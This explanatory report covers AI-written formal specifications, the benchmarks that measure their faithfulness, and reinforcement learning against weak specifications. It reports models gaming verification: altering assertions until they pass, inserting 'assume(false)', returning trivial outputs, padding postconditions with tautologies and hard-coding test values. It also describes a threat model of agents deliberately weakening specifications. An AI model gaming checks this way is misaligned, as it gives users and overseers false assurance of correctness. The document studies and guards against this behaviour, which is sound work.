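# AI systems that write the specifications their own work is checked against

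## What a specification is and why its author matters

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must do, written so that a machine can check the program against it. Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification on every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. Formal verification used to be slow work for specialists. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, had 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script, according to Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025).

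Language models now write programs, the proofs that those programs are correct, and often the specifications too. If one AI system writes both the code and the specification, a successful check shows that the two agree. The check does not compare either one with what the person who asked for the program had in mind. Researchers call this the intent, and it is usually stated only in ordinary language.

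### What the verifier checks

A specification has a precondition, which defines the allowed inputs, and a postcondition, which defines the acceptable outputs for each allowed input. The computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced this way of describing programs in 1969, and current tools still use it. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the programmer writes preconditions after the word "requires" and postconditions after "ensures".

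Write Pre(x) for "input x meets the precondition", p(x) for the output of program p on x, and Post(x, y) for "y is an acceptable output for x". A successful check then establishes this:

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad Pre(x) \Rightarrow Post(x, p(x))$$

The arrow means "implies". The program owes an acceptable output whenever the input is allowed, and owes nothing otherwise.

A verifier is a tool that checks this formula by proof. Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, translates the program and its specification into logical queries and passes them to a solver called z3. In effect, z3 searches for a counterexample, an allowed input that leads to an unacceptable output. Verus accepts the program if z3 reports that none exists for any query. In Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, a person or an AI system instead writes the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks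 each step.

The formula contains a precondition, a postcondition and a program, but not the request. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the consequence with sorting. Somebody asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires the output to be in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets that specification, because nothing in an empty list is out of order. The paper's test set includes 182 Dafny contracts (a contract is a precondition and postcondition attached to a piece of code), each paired with a request it does not match. Dafny passes all 182. The people who built the set chose them that way, so the figure doesn't measure how often such mismatches arise in practice, but it does show that verification doesn't protect against them.

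### Four specifications for one small program

Suppose somebody asks for a program that returns the largest number in a non-empty list of 32-bit integers. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) uses a similar task to explain what verification misses. Here are four specifications for the requested program, with the outputs each accepts for the list [3, 1, 4, 1, 5].

| Specification | Precondition | Postcondition | Accepts 5 | Accepts 3 | Accepts 100 |
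|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any output | The list is not empty | Always true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Upper bound | The list is not empty | The result is at least as large as every element | Yes | No | Yes |
| Exact | The list is not empty | The result is at least as large as every element, and is itself an element | Yes | No | No |
| No input | The list is empty and also not empty | Same as the exact specification | Yes | Yes | Yes |

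The any-output specification passes every program, including one that always returns 7. The upper-bound specification rules out 3, but it passes a program that ignores the list and always returns 2,147,483,647, the largest 32-bit integer. Both specifications also limit what can be proved about calling programs, because a verifier relies on the specification of the called code, not on the code itself. If a caller needs the result to be an element of the list, the verifier can't prove that it is, even if the called code is perfect.

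The flaw in the no-input specification is easy to miss because the postcondition is correct. No list is both empty and not empty, so Pre(x) is false for every x. An implication with a false left-hand side is always true, so the formula holds for any program. Gotshalks (2009), in lecture slides on program contracts, compares preconditions to the terms of a job and says the strongest possible precondition would be ideal for a lazy employee, because the conditions for doing any work never arise. Nobody would write a contradiction as obvious as the one in the table, but two conditions in different parts of a long specification can contradict each other in the same way.

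A faithful specification, like the exact one above, accepts exactly the behaviour that the intent allows. A weak specification, like the upper-bound one, accepts some wrong behaviour. A vacuous specification is an extreme case of a weak one that every program satisfies, either because it accepts every output or because no input meets its precondition. An overly strong specification rejects some correct behaviour. For example, if the exact specification required the result to be strictly greater than every other entry, no output would be acceptable for [5, 5], so a correct program would fail to verify.

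Adding a condition to the postcondition makes a specification harder to satisfy, while adding one to the precondition makes it easier. If the precondition of the exact specification required a list of at least two elements, a program that returned nonsense for [7] could still pass. If there were no precondition, no program could pass, because an empty list has no element to return.

Faithfulness also depends on the request, so nobody can judge it from the specification alone. The program that Huang and colleagues discuss returns −1 for an empty list. If the user wanted that behaviour, the specification labelled exact above would be weak, because it leaves out empty lists. A specification can also reject the right answer and accept a wrong one at the same time. One contract in Amster and colleagues' set is for a request to remove the front element of an array, but describes an array with the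 last element missing.

In practice, weak specifications tend to be less obvious than "always true". *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a Dafny specification, written by GPT-4, for finding the elements that two arrays have in common. It requires that everything in the result appears in both arrays and that the result has no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but an empty list passes because the specification doesn't require the result to include every common element. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) shows a draft that also uses "if" where "if and only if" is needed. The draft is for a program that decides whether an array is a rotated version of a sorted one. It requires the array to have this property if the program answers "true", so a program that always answers "false" passes.

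### Two words that papers use in opposite senses

Researchers usually describe these faults with the words "sound" and "complete", but they disagree on which is which. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject correct behaviour, and complete if it rejects wrong behaviour. Huang and colleagues use the words in roughly the same way, but they compare the specification with the existing program rather than with the intent. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) uses the words the other way round, so a sound specification accepts only intended behaviour and a complete one accepts all of it. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them as *Verus-SpecGym* does.

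So Lahiri's common-elements specification is "sound but incomplete". Dai and colleagues discuss a task that asks for the last position in a list where a number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is no such position. They call one specification for it "complete but unsound" because it permits −1 even when such a position exists. Both specifications have the same fault, which is that they accept wrong answers. "Soundness" also has a third meaning when applied to the verifier, where it means that the tool never accepts a false proof. To avoid this confusion, this report uses "weak" and "overly strong" instead of "sound" and "complete" from here on, whichever convention a source follows.

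### Tests are specifications too

A test pairs an input with an expected output, so it is a specification with a very narrow precondition. For example, if the input is [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], the output must be 5. Lahiri describes a range of specifications, from tests through assertions checked while the program runs to full logical contracts. A test suite is a partial specification because it leaves all other inputs unconstrained, so a program that stores the expected answers in a lookup table passes every test.

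*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), an essay by Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, describes a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic built with AI agents. According to de Moura, the compiler hard-codes values to satisfy its test suite. A proof covering all inputs would prevent this, but it would not catch a wrong expected answer in a test or a wrong postcondition.

### A proof needs no trust in its author, but a specification does

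Kleppmann points out that it does not matter if a language model writes a nonsensical proof, because the proof checker will reject it and the model has to try again. The strictest procedure in The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* applies this idea to proofs from a party who may be hostile. Somebody trustworthy writes a file containing only the statements to prove, and the other party submits the proofs. A tool called comparator checks that the statements match exactly, including every definition they rely on, and can run the proofs through several independently written kernels. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, which this procedure is designed to handle.

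Comparator cannot check whether the file contains the right statements. Lean can establish that somebody has proved a statement, but the manual leaves it to human readers to decide whether it is the statement anyone wanted.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a "verified" verdict to be reliable. It excludes proofs and the code they cover, but includes the checking software, which sometimes has bugs. In July 2026 Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug in Lean's kernel that a malicious program could exploit to get any theorem accepted, even a false one, according to the release note for The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026). The developers fixed it, and comparator was not vulnerable. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found cases where z3 and other solvers wrongly report that no counterexample exists. These defects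 are serious, but engineers know how to address them by writing a second checker and seeing whether the two disagree.

The specification is also inside the trusted base, and it is harder to cross-check because the standard it has to meet is in the user's head. Lahiri argues that only the user can finally say whether a specification is correct. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to the specification, and thinks that letting AI help translate between ordinary and formal language "seems like a manageable risk". That looks optimistic, because Agarwal and colleagues found that models often fail to write a faithful specification even for problems they can solve in code.

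### Three ways a single author can go wrong

An author who misreads a request can repeat the mistake in both the code and its specification. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4]. If a model chooses the first reading and writes both the code and a postcondition to match, the proof succeeds, and a user who wanted the second reading gets a verified program that does the wrong thing. De Moura argues that proving helps here because it makes assumptions explicit, and wrong ones show up as steps that nobody can prove. That works when the code and the specification rest on different assumptions, but a misreading they share won't make any step fail.

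The usual workflow makes this more likely. In *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026), a benchmark, the model writes a specification from the request and then writes the code from that specification, so any error in the specification passes into the code. Asking the same model again may not help much. When Dai and colleagues took thirty specifications from one model for the task with the −1 answer, the wrong one described above appeared eight times and the correct one five times. This is the main argument for independent authorship, in which a person or system other than the code's author writes the specification. Independent authorship helps only to the extent that the two authors make different mistakes.

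A second danger is that rewarding a pass favours easy checks. Correct code fails against an overly strong specification, so somebody has to investigate, but a weak specification causes no failures that would prompt an investigation. An author who controls both the code and the specification, and keeps revising until the verifier accepts, will therefore tend to remove the requirements that caused failures and never look for missing ones, even without a bad motive. *LiveFMBench* (2026) includes a case in which a model failed to work out what values a loop could produce and changed the assertion until verification succeeded.

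De Moura describes a milder case. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rewrote the zlib compression library in Lean and proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original, but only for data under a gigabyte. The model chose that limit because it was enough to finish the proof, not because the task required it. The condition is harmless and easy to see in the theorem, but it reflects the same pressure to write a specification that can be proved, and that pressure becomes far stronger if developers also train a model on whether its specifications verify.

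The remaining possibility is that an agent weakens the specification deliberately. Philipp built a system in which AI agents write all the code and proofs, and his threat model includes an agent that weakens a specification until it is trivial. He cites a model that learned to insert the line "assume(false)" into its proofs. This works like the no-input trick, since anything follows from a false assumption. A tool can search for such lines, but a weakened postcondition looks like any other postcondition. It would often be hard to tell from the result alone whether an agent cheated or just did whatever worked, as with the altered assertion in *LiveFMBench*. Philipp treats both cases the same way. He designs for an agent that behaves like an adversary rewarded for passing, and lets a specification into the trusted base only after a human has reviewed it.

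The question of who writes the specification also comes up in proposals for making AI itself safe. One proposal is a gatekeeper, a system that lets an AI's output through only if it is shown to meet a specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which effects on it are acceptable, and a verifier. The AI can remain a black box, so safety depends on these three parts. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British government research programme in this area, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in specifications and their surrounding assumptions as proofs become easier to produce.

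## How AI-written specifications fail: two benchmarks

A verifier can't check whether the specification it works from is faithful to the request, so measuring how often models write faithful ones requires another standard. One option is a reference specification that an expert has written or approved. Another is an LLM judge, a language model that reads the request and the specification and decides whether they match. Agarwal and colleagues avoided both because references are expensive and LLM judges can miss subtle errors. Their benchmark, Verus-SpecGym, which they released in May 2026, checks each specification on concrete examples instead.

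Its 581 tasks come from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The model receives a problem in ordinary language and writes a precondition and a postcondition for it in Verus, but doesn't have to solve the problem.

### Test cases from contestants' attacks

A Verus specification is a logical statement, which a computer can't normally run on an example. Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that translates specifications into ordinary Rust code, so that a condition on every element of a list becomes a loop over the list. For each example, the evaluator first tries to prove with Verus that the specification accepts or rejects it. If neither proof succeeds, the evaluator runs the translated code.

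The examples fall into four groups: valid inputs, invalid inputs, right outputs and wrong outputs. Codeforces's official tests supply the valid inputs and right outputs. The invalid inputs and wrong outputs come mainly from "hacks", in which a contestant can propose an input designed to break another contestant's program after it has passed the official tests. If Codeforces rules the input invalid, it joins the invalid inputs. If the input is valid and the program answers wrongly, the input and the answer together become a wrong-output example. On average, a problem has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong outputs. A specification passes only if it classifies all of a problem's examples correctly.

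The paper illustrates the groups with binary search, a fast way to find a number in a sorted list. The task is to return the leftmost position of a number k, counting from zero, or −1 if k is absent. Each specification below has one fault, and an example from a different group exposes each fault.

| Faulty part | Fault | Example that exposes it | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition | Requires every number to be larger than the one before | Rejects [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], a valid input | A program that goes wrong on repeated numbers can pass |
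| Precondition | Checks only the length of the list | Accepts [3, 2, 3], which is not sorted | A correct binary search fails |
| Postcondition | Allows only positions where k occurs | Rejects −1 for k = 24 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] | A correct program fails |
| Postcondition | Allows any position where k occurs | Accepts position 3 for k = 20 in the same list, where the answer is 1 | A program that returns any match can pass |

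A stricter precondition makes a specification easier to satisfy, so the first fault makes the specification weak and the second makes it too strong. Verus-SpecGym counts all four faults as failures, so its pass rate measures faithfulness and doesn't directly show how often a wrong program would get through.

### Scores in May 2026

Each model worked as an agent that could run Verus, read its error messages and revise its draft, with a limit of 75 minutes and $2.50 per problem. It could see three examples of valid inputs or correct outputs, but no invalid inputs or incorrect outputs.

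| Model | Passed all valid inputs and right outputs | Passed all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI) | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 (open) | 24.8% | 21.5% |

Adding the bad examples lowered GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 77% to 58%. If the benchmark had checked only whether specifications accept good behaviour, about a quarter of that model's apparent successes would have been wrong. The open models' scores are harder to interpret because many of their specifications didn't compile, which may reflect unfamiliarity with Verus more than a misreading of the problem.

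Results also varied between attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 56% and 58% on each of three full runs of the benchmark, but it solved a different set of problems each time. It solved 75.6% of the problems at least once and only 34.8% all three times. Even on the easiest problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about one in ten.

These models are no longer the newest. On 29 October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 and three other models shared first place with 100% on Vals AI's *ProofBench*, a test of writing formally verified mathematical proofs. ProofBench doesn't test specification writing, but models that have improved this much at proofs have probably improved at specifications too, so the May scores are best read as a record of what earlier models could do.

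### What the faulty specifications got wrong

One Codeforces problem requires a program to split a range of whole numbers into pairs, so that the two numbers in each pair have no common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a postcondition that ruled out only pairs in which both numbers are even. The postcondition therefore accepted 3 and 6, which share the factor 3, and two hacks contained this pair.

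Another problem is to choose, from sticks of various lengths, four that form a rectangle with the smallest possible ratio of squared perimeter to area. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a helper function to compare two rectangles by this ratio but never used it, so its specification accepted any rectangle the sticks could form. Kimi K2.6's specification required only two pairs of equal numbers, so it accepted sticks that weren't in the input, including sticks of length −1.

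Gemini 3.1 Pro made the opposite mistake on a problem about counting the whole-number points that a set of circles covers. Its postcondition was in effect a program that collected horizontal intervals, sorted them, merged overlaps and added up the lengths. A specification that calculates the answer can have bugs like any other code, and this one rejected correct answers, including 13 for five identical circles of radius 2. Claude Opus 4.6 used a simpler method, counting the points column by column, and its specification passed every test.

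Models often make these mistakes on problems they know how to solve. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote faulty specifications for 245 problems. Agarwal and colleagues had Python code from the same model for 187 of those with exactly one correct output for each input, where tests can judge a program fairly. The model had solved 153 of the 187, or 82%. Some of the gap between its code and its specifications comes from the language, since 54 of the 245 specifications didn't compile and models are trained on far more Python than Verus. The other 191 compiled but were wrong. If a specification's only fault is that it is too weak, the model's correct program will pass it, but a later version with a bug may pass too.

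### CLEVER and the hidden reference

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports a much higher success rate on CLEVER, a 2025 benchmark of 161 small programming problems in Lean. In CLEVER, the model first writes a specification from a description, without seeing the benchmark's reference specification. It then receives the reference and must prove that the two are equivalent. Finally, it writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In the original 2025 tests, which allowed ten minutes, the best systems completed the equivalence step for 3 of the 161 problems and the whole process for 1.

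Sosso and colleagues tried three newer agents. The strongest, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, wrote an arguably valid specification for 159 problems (98.8%) in at least one of three runs with different prompts. In the two runs that covered every problem, its success rates were 91.3% and 97.5%. But it proved equivalence to the reference for only 67 problems (41.6%).

Most of that difference comes from the references. People wrote them, and 80 of the 161 are arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. One reference picks out the smallest prime number in a list when the description requires the largest. Another, for a program that encrypts text, shifts the letters in the wrong direction. In 48 cases the person writing the reference got a detail of Lean wrong, for example by writing "the input is valid and the result is right" where the task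 needed "if the input is valid, the result is right". No program can satisfy the "and" version on an invalid input. A model that writes a faithful specification can't prove it equivalent to a reference like these, because the two aren't equivalent.

Proving programs correct exposed only about half of these faults. Claude still wrote and verified a program for 34 of the 81 problems whose reference or supporting definition was flawed, and it did so more often when the flaw made the reference weak.

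Even a sound reference can reject a good answer if the description has more than one reasonable reading. Among the 80 problems with sound references, Claude wrote valid specifications for 78 and proved equivalence to the reference for 65. In two of the problems it never matched, the reference ignores the order of the output list, while Claude's specification requires the original order. Sosso and colleagues took the 105 problems that Claude had not matched using the more detailed of the first two prompts and asked it for every reasonable reading of each. Of the 290 specifications it wrote, 15 matched a reference.

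A specification can follow a reasonable reading of a problem and still be impossible to meet. In one CLEVER problem, the program must find a root of a polynomial, and Claude's specifications required an exact root. The reference specification accepts an approximate root, although the problem description doesn't mention approximation. CLEVER also requires the answer to be a fraction, and x³ + 2 has no root that is a fraction, so no program can meet the exact specification.

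The equivalence test can also accept a bad specification. Write P(f, x) for "program f meets the model's specification on input x" and Q(f, x) for the same with the reference. CLEVER requires a proof of this statement:

$$\text{for every program } f:\quad \big(\text{for every } x,\ P(f,x)\big) \Leftrightarrow \big(\text{for every } x,\ Q(f,x)\big)$$

The double arrow means that both sides are true or both are false. If each specification has some input for which no output is acceptable, no program f satisfies either one. Both sides are then false for every f, so the statement holds even if the specifications have nothing else in common. Claude proved two equivalences of this kind. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring P and Q to agree on each input separately, or requiring a program that provably meets each specification.

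### How far to trust an LLM judge

The 98.8% figure is based on a judgement, not a proof. A fresh copy of the agent made the judgement while attempting the equivalence proof, and the researchers then inspected its reasoning. The figure's reliability therefore depends partly on how well language models judge specifications.

Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-5.3-Codex to judge 527 of its own specifications, all of which compiled. It approved 49 of the 191 that had failed at least one test (26%) and rejected 26 of the 336 that had passed every test (8%). A few of those 26 may have had real faults that the tests missed. Keeping only the approved specifications would be a useful filter, but 14% of them would still be faulty, compared with 36% of the full set.

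The other two agents in the CLEVER study did better at finding faults in its references. Across their runs, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 flagged 76 of the 81 flawed problems and Kimi K2.5 flagged 62. GPT-5.4 also raised false alarms on 8 of the 80 sound references, and Kimi on one. These agents had several chances to notice a flaw, and they tried to prove a specification equivalent to one of their own instead of just reading it. A failed proof can reveal differences that are easy to miss when reading. The catch rates may be somewhat too high, however, because the list of flaws came from Claude's findings, so a flaw that Claude missed doesn't count against the others.

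### Why the two success rates differ so much

Claude Opus 4.6 scored 51.1% on Verus-SpecGym and between 91.3% and 97.5% in single runs on CLEVER, so a difference in models doesn't explain the gap in scores.

Grading explains part of the difference. A Verus-SpecGym specification fails if it misclassifies even one of more than two hundred examples, many of them written by people trying to expose errors. On CLEVER, a specification counts as valid if the agent finds it defensible, and nobody tested it against such adversarial examples. When Claude later tried to write programs for its CLEVER specifications, it found some faults that the comparison with the reference had missed, so the true figure is probably a little lower than reported.

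The two benchmarks also use different kinds of problems. CLEVER's come from HumanEval, a widely known 2021 set of short Python exercises. Codeforces problems have long lists of input limits, and some include a guarantee that is easy to overlook. In one problem, all but one of the input rectangles are guaranteed to share a common point. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both left this out of their preconditions, although a proof that a program is correct would need it.

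Working conditions may explain some of the rest. On CLEVER, Claude Code had up to an hour per attempt and no fixed spending limit. Its specifications had to compile in Lean but didn't have to be runnable. On Verus-SpecGym, Opus 4.6 failed about a third of the examples in each of the four groups. A model that tended to write weak specifications would fail mostly on bad examples, so the even spread suggests that many of its attempts didn't compile or reached the spending limit.

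Together, the studies suggest that by mid-2026 the best models could usually specify a short, familiar function but were much less reliable when a problem had many conditions.

### A textbook answer to a question about a real system

Both benchmarks use small, self-contained problems, whereas *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses eleven pieces of real software, including a lock from an operating system and databases that keep copies of their data on several machines. The model has to describe each one in TLA+, a language for specifying a system as a set of states and the allowed steps between them. The description is supposed to match what the existing code does rather than what the user intended, so a perfect description of faulty code will include the fault.

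SysMoBench checks each TLA+ description in four ways. The description must have correct syntax, and it must run in TLC, a tool that explores the states a description can reach. It must also match the real system's behavior, which the researchers test by recording the system as it runs and checking whether the description allows the recorded steps. Finally, it must have properties that engineers expect, such as never letting two threads hold the same lock at once. Cheng and colleagues avoided LLM judges because they found them unreliable and hard to interpret.

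The team describes what prompted the work in *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, a 2026 article for SIGOPS, a society of operating-systems researchers. They had asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd implements Raft, a published method for keeping copies of data consistent. The resulting specification had correct syntax and ran in TLC, but it was essentially the one from the appendix of the original Raft paper and contained very little about Etcd.

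Claude Sonnet's description of ZooKeeper, a service whose servers elect a leader by exchanging votes, had a similar problem. Each real server keeps only the latest vote from every other server. The description instead added every new vote to a growing set, a common pattern in textbooks, so a server's old and new votes could both count. It also blocked messages from a later election round, which real servers handle by first updating their own round number. The syntax and running checks detected neither fault.

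In the 2026 tests, leading models had near-perfect syntax scores but averaged about 46% on conformance and 41% on the expected properties. The original 2025 results were lower. Of four models that worked directly from Etcd's code, only Claude Sonnet 4 reached the conformance check, where it scored 8%.

These figures are for models that answer from the material they receive. SIGOPS also reports that coding agents such as Claude Code, which can explore the code, are already strong at this task, and that the team's own agent, Specula, gets full marks on conformance and expected properties. Better tools and feedback therefore seem able to largely eliminate textbook answers. But full marks cover only what the recordings contain. In one run, a lock operation never occurred in the recording, so the part of the description that dealt with it was not tested.

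A blog review also titled *SysMoBench* (2026) asks whether the conformance score penalises good abstraction. Engineers write TLA+ descriptions partly to leave out detail, and a description that leaves out more than the recordings do can fail the check. Cheng and colleagues reduce this problem by listing, for each system, which actions the description must include and which it should omit. This makes the scoring fairer, but it also means that they, not the model, decide what belongs in the description.

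### Obvious properties and subtle ones

Supplying the expected properties also spares the model the difficult job of choosing them. Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches TLA+, argues in *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026) that models do this job badly. His main example is a project with AI-written specifications, including one in Alloy, another specification language. The Alloy specification allows a data import if the policy permits unsigned data or if the data is signed. It then checks that unsigned data can't be imported when the policy forbids it, and that signed data can be imported. Both properties follow immediately from the definition, so at most they check that the author wrote the rule down correctly. The file also didn't compile, which suggests that nobody had run it.

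Wayne calls these "obvious properties". They fail when somebody forgets a condition or doesn't update a variable. Subtle properties fail because of the order in which events occur or bad behaviour spread over several steps, and he thinks most of the value of formal methods lies in catching these failures. In response to Kleppmann's and de Moura's forecasts that AI will bring formal verification into general use, he argues that making specifications easy to write doesn't help if they check very little.

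Wayne's evidence is informal, and he wrote that his article might be "laughably obsolete by June". He draws on specifications he has come across, many of them by beginners, and doesn't count how often the problem occurs. He also describes a much richer property that an experienced engineer got from a model, and says he can usually get more out of models than his clients can, so the weakness may lie partly in what people ask for. But even with explicit instructions, he and a client couldn't get Claude to write a good liveness property, which states that something must eventually happen. The 2025 results from Cheng and colleagues fit that experience. In their test, models' descriptions violated 42% of the liveness properties they were supposed to have, compared with 8% of the safety properties, which state that something bad never happens. However, the test measured whether models could satisfy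 properties that someone else had written, which is a different skill from thinking of them.

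## Training a model against weak specifications

Weak specifications do more harm when developers use them to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn higher rewards more likely. A verifier is useful as a scoring rule because it is automatic and very rarely accepts a false proof. But it rewards agreement with the specification, so if the specification accepts wrong programs, training can make wrong programs more common.

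Tan (2026) describes a case of training against weak specifications in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis at MIT. Tan trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write Dafny programs. Each task had a plain-language description, a formal specification and an empty program for the model to fill in. A program earned 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it compiled but didn't verify, and 0 otherwise. It also earned 0 if it changed the specification or used a command that switches verification off.

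On 265 tasks that Tan kept out of training, the average reward rose from 2.2% of the maximum to 58.1%. Little of this gain came from the partial credit for compiling, because even if all the other programs compiled, at least 53% must have passed verification.

### Two hollow successes

Tan then read the programs the model wrote for five of these tasks at different points in training. The verified ones were often only about a line long, and the model soon settled into repeating the same templates.

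One task, about packing cowbells, required a program that takes two integers and a list and returns an integer. Its postcondition was "result >= 0", which the model satisfied with a program that always returns 0.

Another task was to compute the remaining area of a farm with sides a and b. The specification defined a helper function, RemainingFarmArea, as ab − a − b + 1, and the postcondition required the result to equal the function's value. The model's program only called the function.

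The verifier was right to accept both programs. Zero is at least zero whatever the input, and RemainingFarmArea(a, b) always equals itself.

The two tasks have different faults, though. The cowbell specification is weak, and anyone who relied on the verified program would get wrong answers. The farm specification accepts only one answer for each input, so the program is right if the formula is. It is still a bad training task, because the model can earn full reward without working out a solution. Dafny lets authors mark a function as "ghost", so that specifications can use it but running code can't. That would have blocked the direct call, but the model could still have copied the formula.

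Tan's training method reinforces such shortcuts. The model makes eight attempts at each task, and training favours those that score above the group's average. Suppose that in seven attempts at the cowbell task, the model tries to solve the real problem but writes programs that compile and don't verify. In the eighth, it writes a program that returns 0, which does verify. The average reward is about 0.21, so training makes the eighth program more likely and the other seven less likely. The prompt describes the real problem, but that description has no effect on the reward.

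Tan concludes that the 58.1% figure overstated the model's progress. Five tasks are too few to show by how much.

### Who wrote the specifications

The specifications come from *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), a project that Tan also worked on. The model that Tan trained didn't write any of them. The team used a language model to turn exercises from APPS, a collection of Python problems with descriptions and tests, into Dafny specifications. An LLM judge compared specifications with their sources to catch translations that made the task trivial.

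Some faulty specifications passed the team's quality checks. The team inspected a random sample of solved tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean, and judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and another 15% poorly translated. Tan's first run may have had a higher proportion of faulty specifications, because it used 883 tasks, the same number of APPS tasks that the team had in Dafny before its quality checks removed 206 of them.

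Different models wrote the specifications and the programs, which is a form of independent authorship. This prevented the model writing a program from weakening its specification, but it didn't make the specifications good.

Human authors leave similar gaps, and models can exploit them without special training. The task in one of the benchmark's Lean problems, which comes from CLEVER, is to sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification requires that a number be in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. An empty result always satisfies this, because both conditions are false for every number. An off-the-shelf model returned the empty list and proved that it met the specification.

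### Filtering the tasks

To address this, Tan filtered the tasks. This time he started from all 2,334 Dafny tasks in the benchmark and had Claude Opus 4.5 score each from 0 to 3 on how faithful the specification was to the description, how much of the solution it leaked, and how hard the task was. He kept the 1,149 nontrivial tasks whose specifications were reasonably faithful and leaked little or none of the solution. Only 29% of the APPS tasks survived, compared with 58% of the rest. Some tasks were rejected only because they were too easy, so these figures don't measure how many specifications were faulty. Some faulty specifications also probably got past the filter, because it relied on an LLM judge.

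Tan trained the 7B model again on the filtered tasks, then ran a third experiment with a larger model. The larger model had up to four attempts at each task and received the verifier's error messages after each failure. Changing the specification or bypassing the verifier now lost the model half a point instead of earning nothing. This penalty is a milder safeguard than preventing the model from editing the specification.

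| Run | Model | Measure on tasks kept out of training | Before training | Best | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original APPS tasks | 7B | Average reward, one attempt | 2.2% | 58.1% | 53.9% |
| Filtered tasks | 7B | Average reward, one attempt | 0.3% | 24.7% | 9.7% |
| Filtered tasks with feedback | 30B | Share verified within four attempts | 5.4% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

The last two runs, which used different systems, ended with scores of 9.7% and 31.1%. The thesis's abstract describes this as an improvement, but Tan warns against attributing the difference to feedback alone. The model's size, the training software, the reward, the number of attempts and the measure all changed between the runs. The 9.7% includes partial credit for programs that only compiled, so the share that verified was probably lower.

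The rise from 5.4% to 31.1% within the third run is a better guide to what training achieved. The model didn't learn much about repairing its mistakes, since 87 of the 90 successes in the logged held-out attempts came on the first try. Some of the successes may still mean little, because Tan's automatic checks catch edits to a specification but can't reliably detect one that was weak or leaky from the start.

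Filtering also has a cost. Because the method compares attempts at the same task, it learns nothing from a task on which every attempt gets the same reward. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the reward is simply pass or fail, the chance that a group of K attempts contains both successes and failures is:

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K$$

If a model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt, there is a 99% chance that eight attempts will include both a success and a failure. If its chance of solving the task is 1%, that figure falls to 8%. Weak specifications gave the untrained model some early successes to learn from. Without these specifications, most tasks were too hard for it to learn from. Tan suggests starting with tasks the model sometimes solves and moving to harder ones as it improves.

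### When the model writes the specification

Tan's experiment shows that training can steer a model towards weaknesses already in its specifications, but not that a model would create them. A model that writes its own specifications has more freedom, because it could write "result >= 0" itself.

In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by training models to add specifications to Dafny code. The models first learned from 3,000 examples, and the team then rewarded some of them for specifications that compiled and verified. The team compared the models' specifications with reference specifications written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

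| Training | Smallest model (0.5B): verified | Smallest model: at least as strong as the reference | Largest model (14B): verified | Largest model: at least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 33.6% | 18.0% | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| Reward for verifying | 92.8% | 20.7% | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| Reward for verifying and for strength | 65.8% | 30.1% | 85.9% | 55.3% |

Rewarding models for passing verification raised the largest model's pass rate by 30 percentage points, but the share of specifications that matched or beat the reference rose by only 3 points. The models had learned to leave out conditions that were hard to prove and to add ones that were always true. One specification for setting up a game board included the postconditions "123 > 122" and "-1.111 == -1.111".

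The extra reward for strength in the last row went to specifications that passed two tests. Using "ref" for the reference and "new" for the model's version, the tests are:

$$Pre_{ref}(x) \Rightarrow Pre_{new}(x)$$

$$Pre_{ref}(x) \Rightarrow \big(Post_{new}(x,y) \Rightarrow Post_{ref}(x,y)\big)$$

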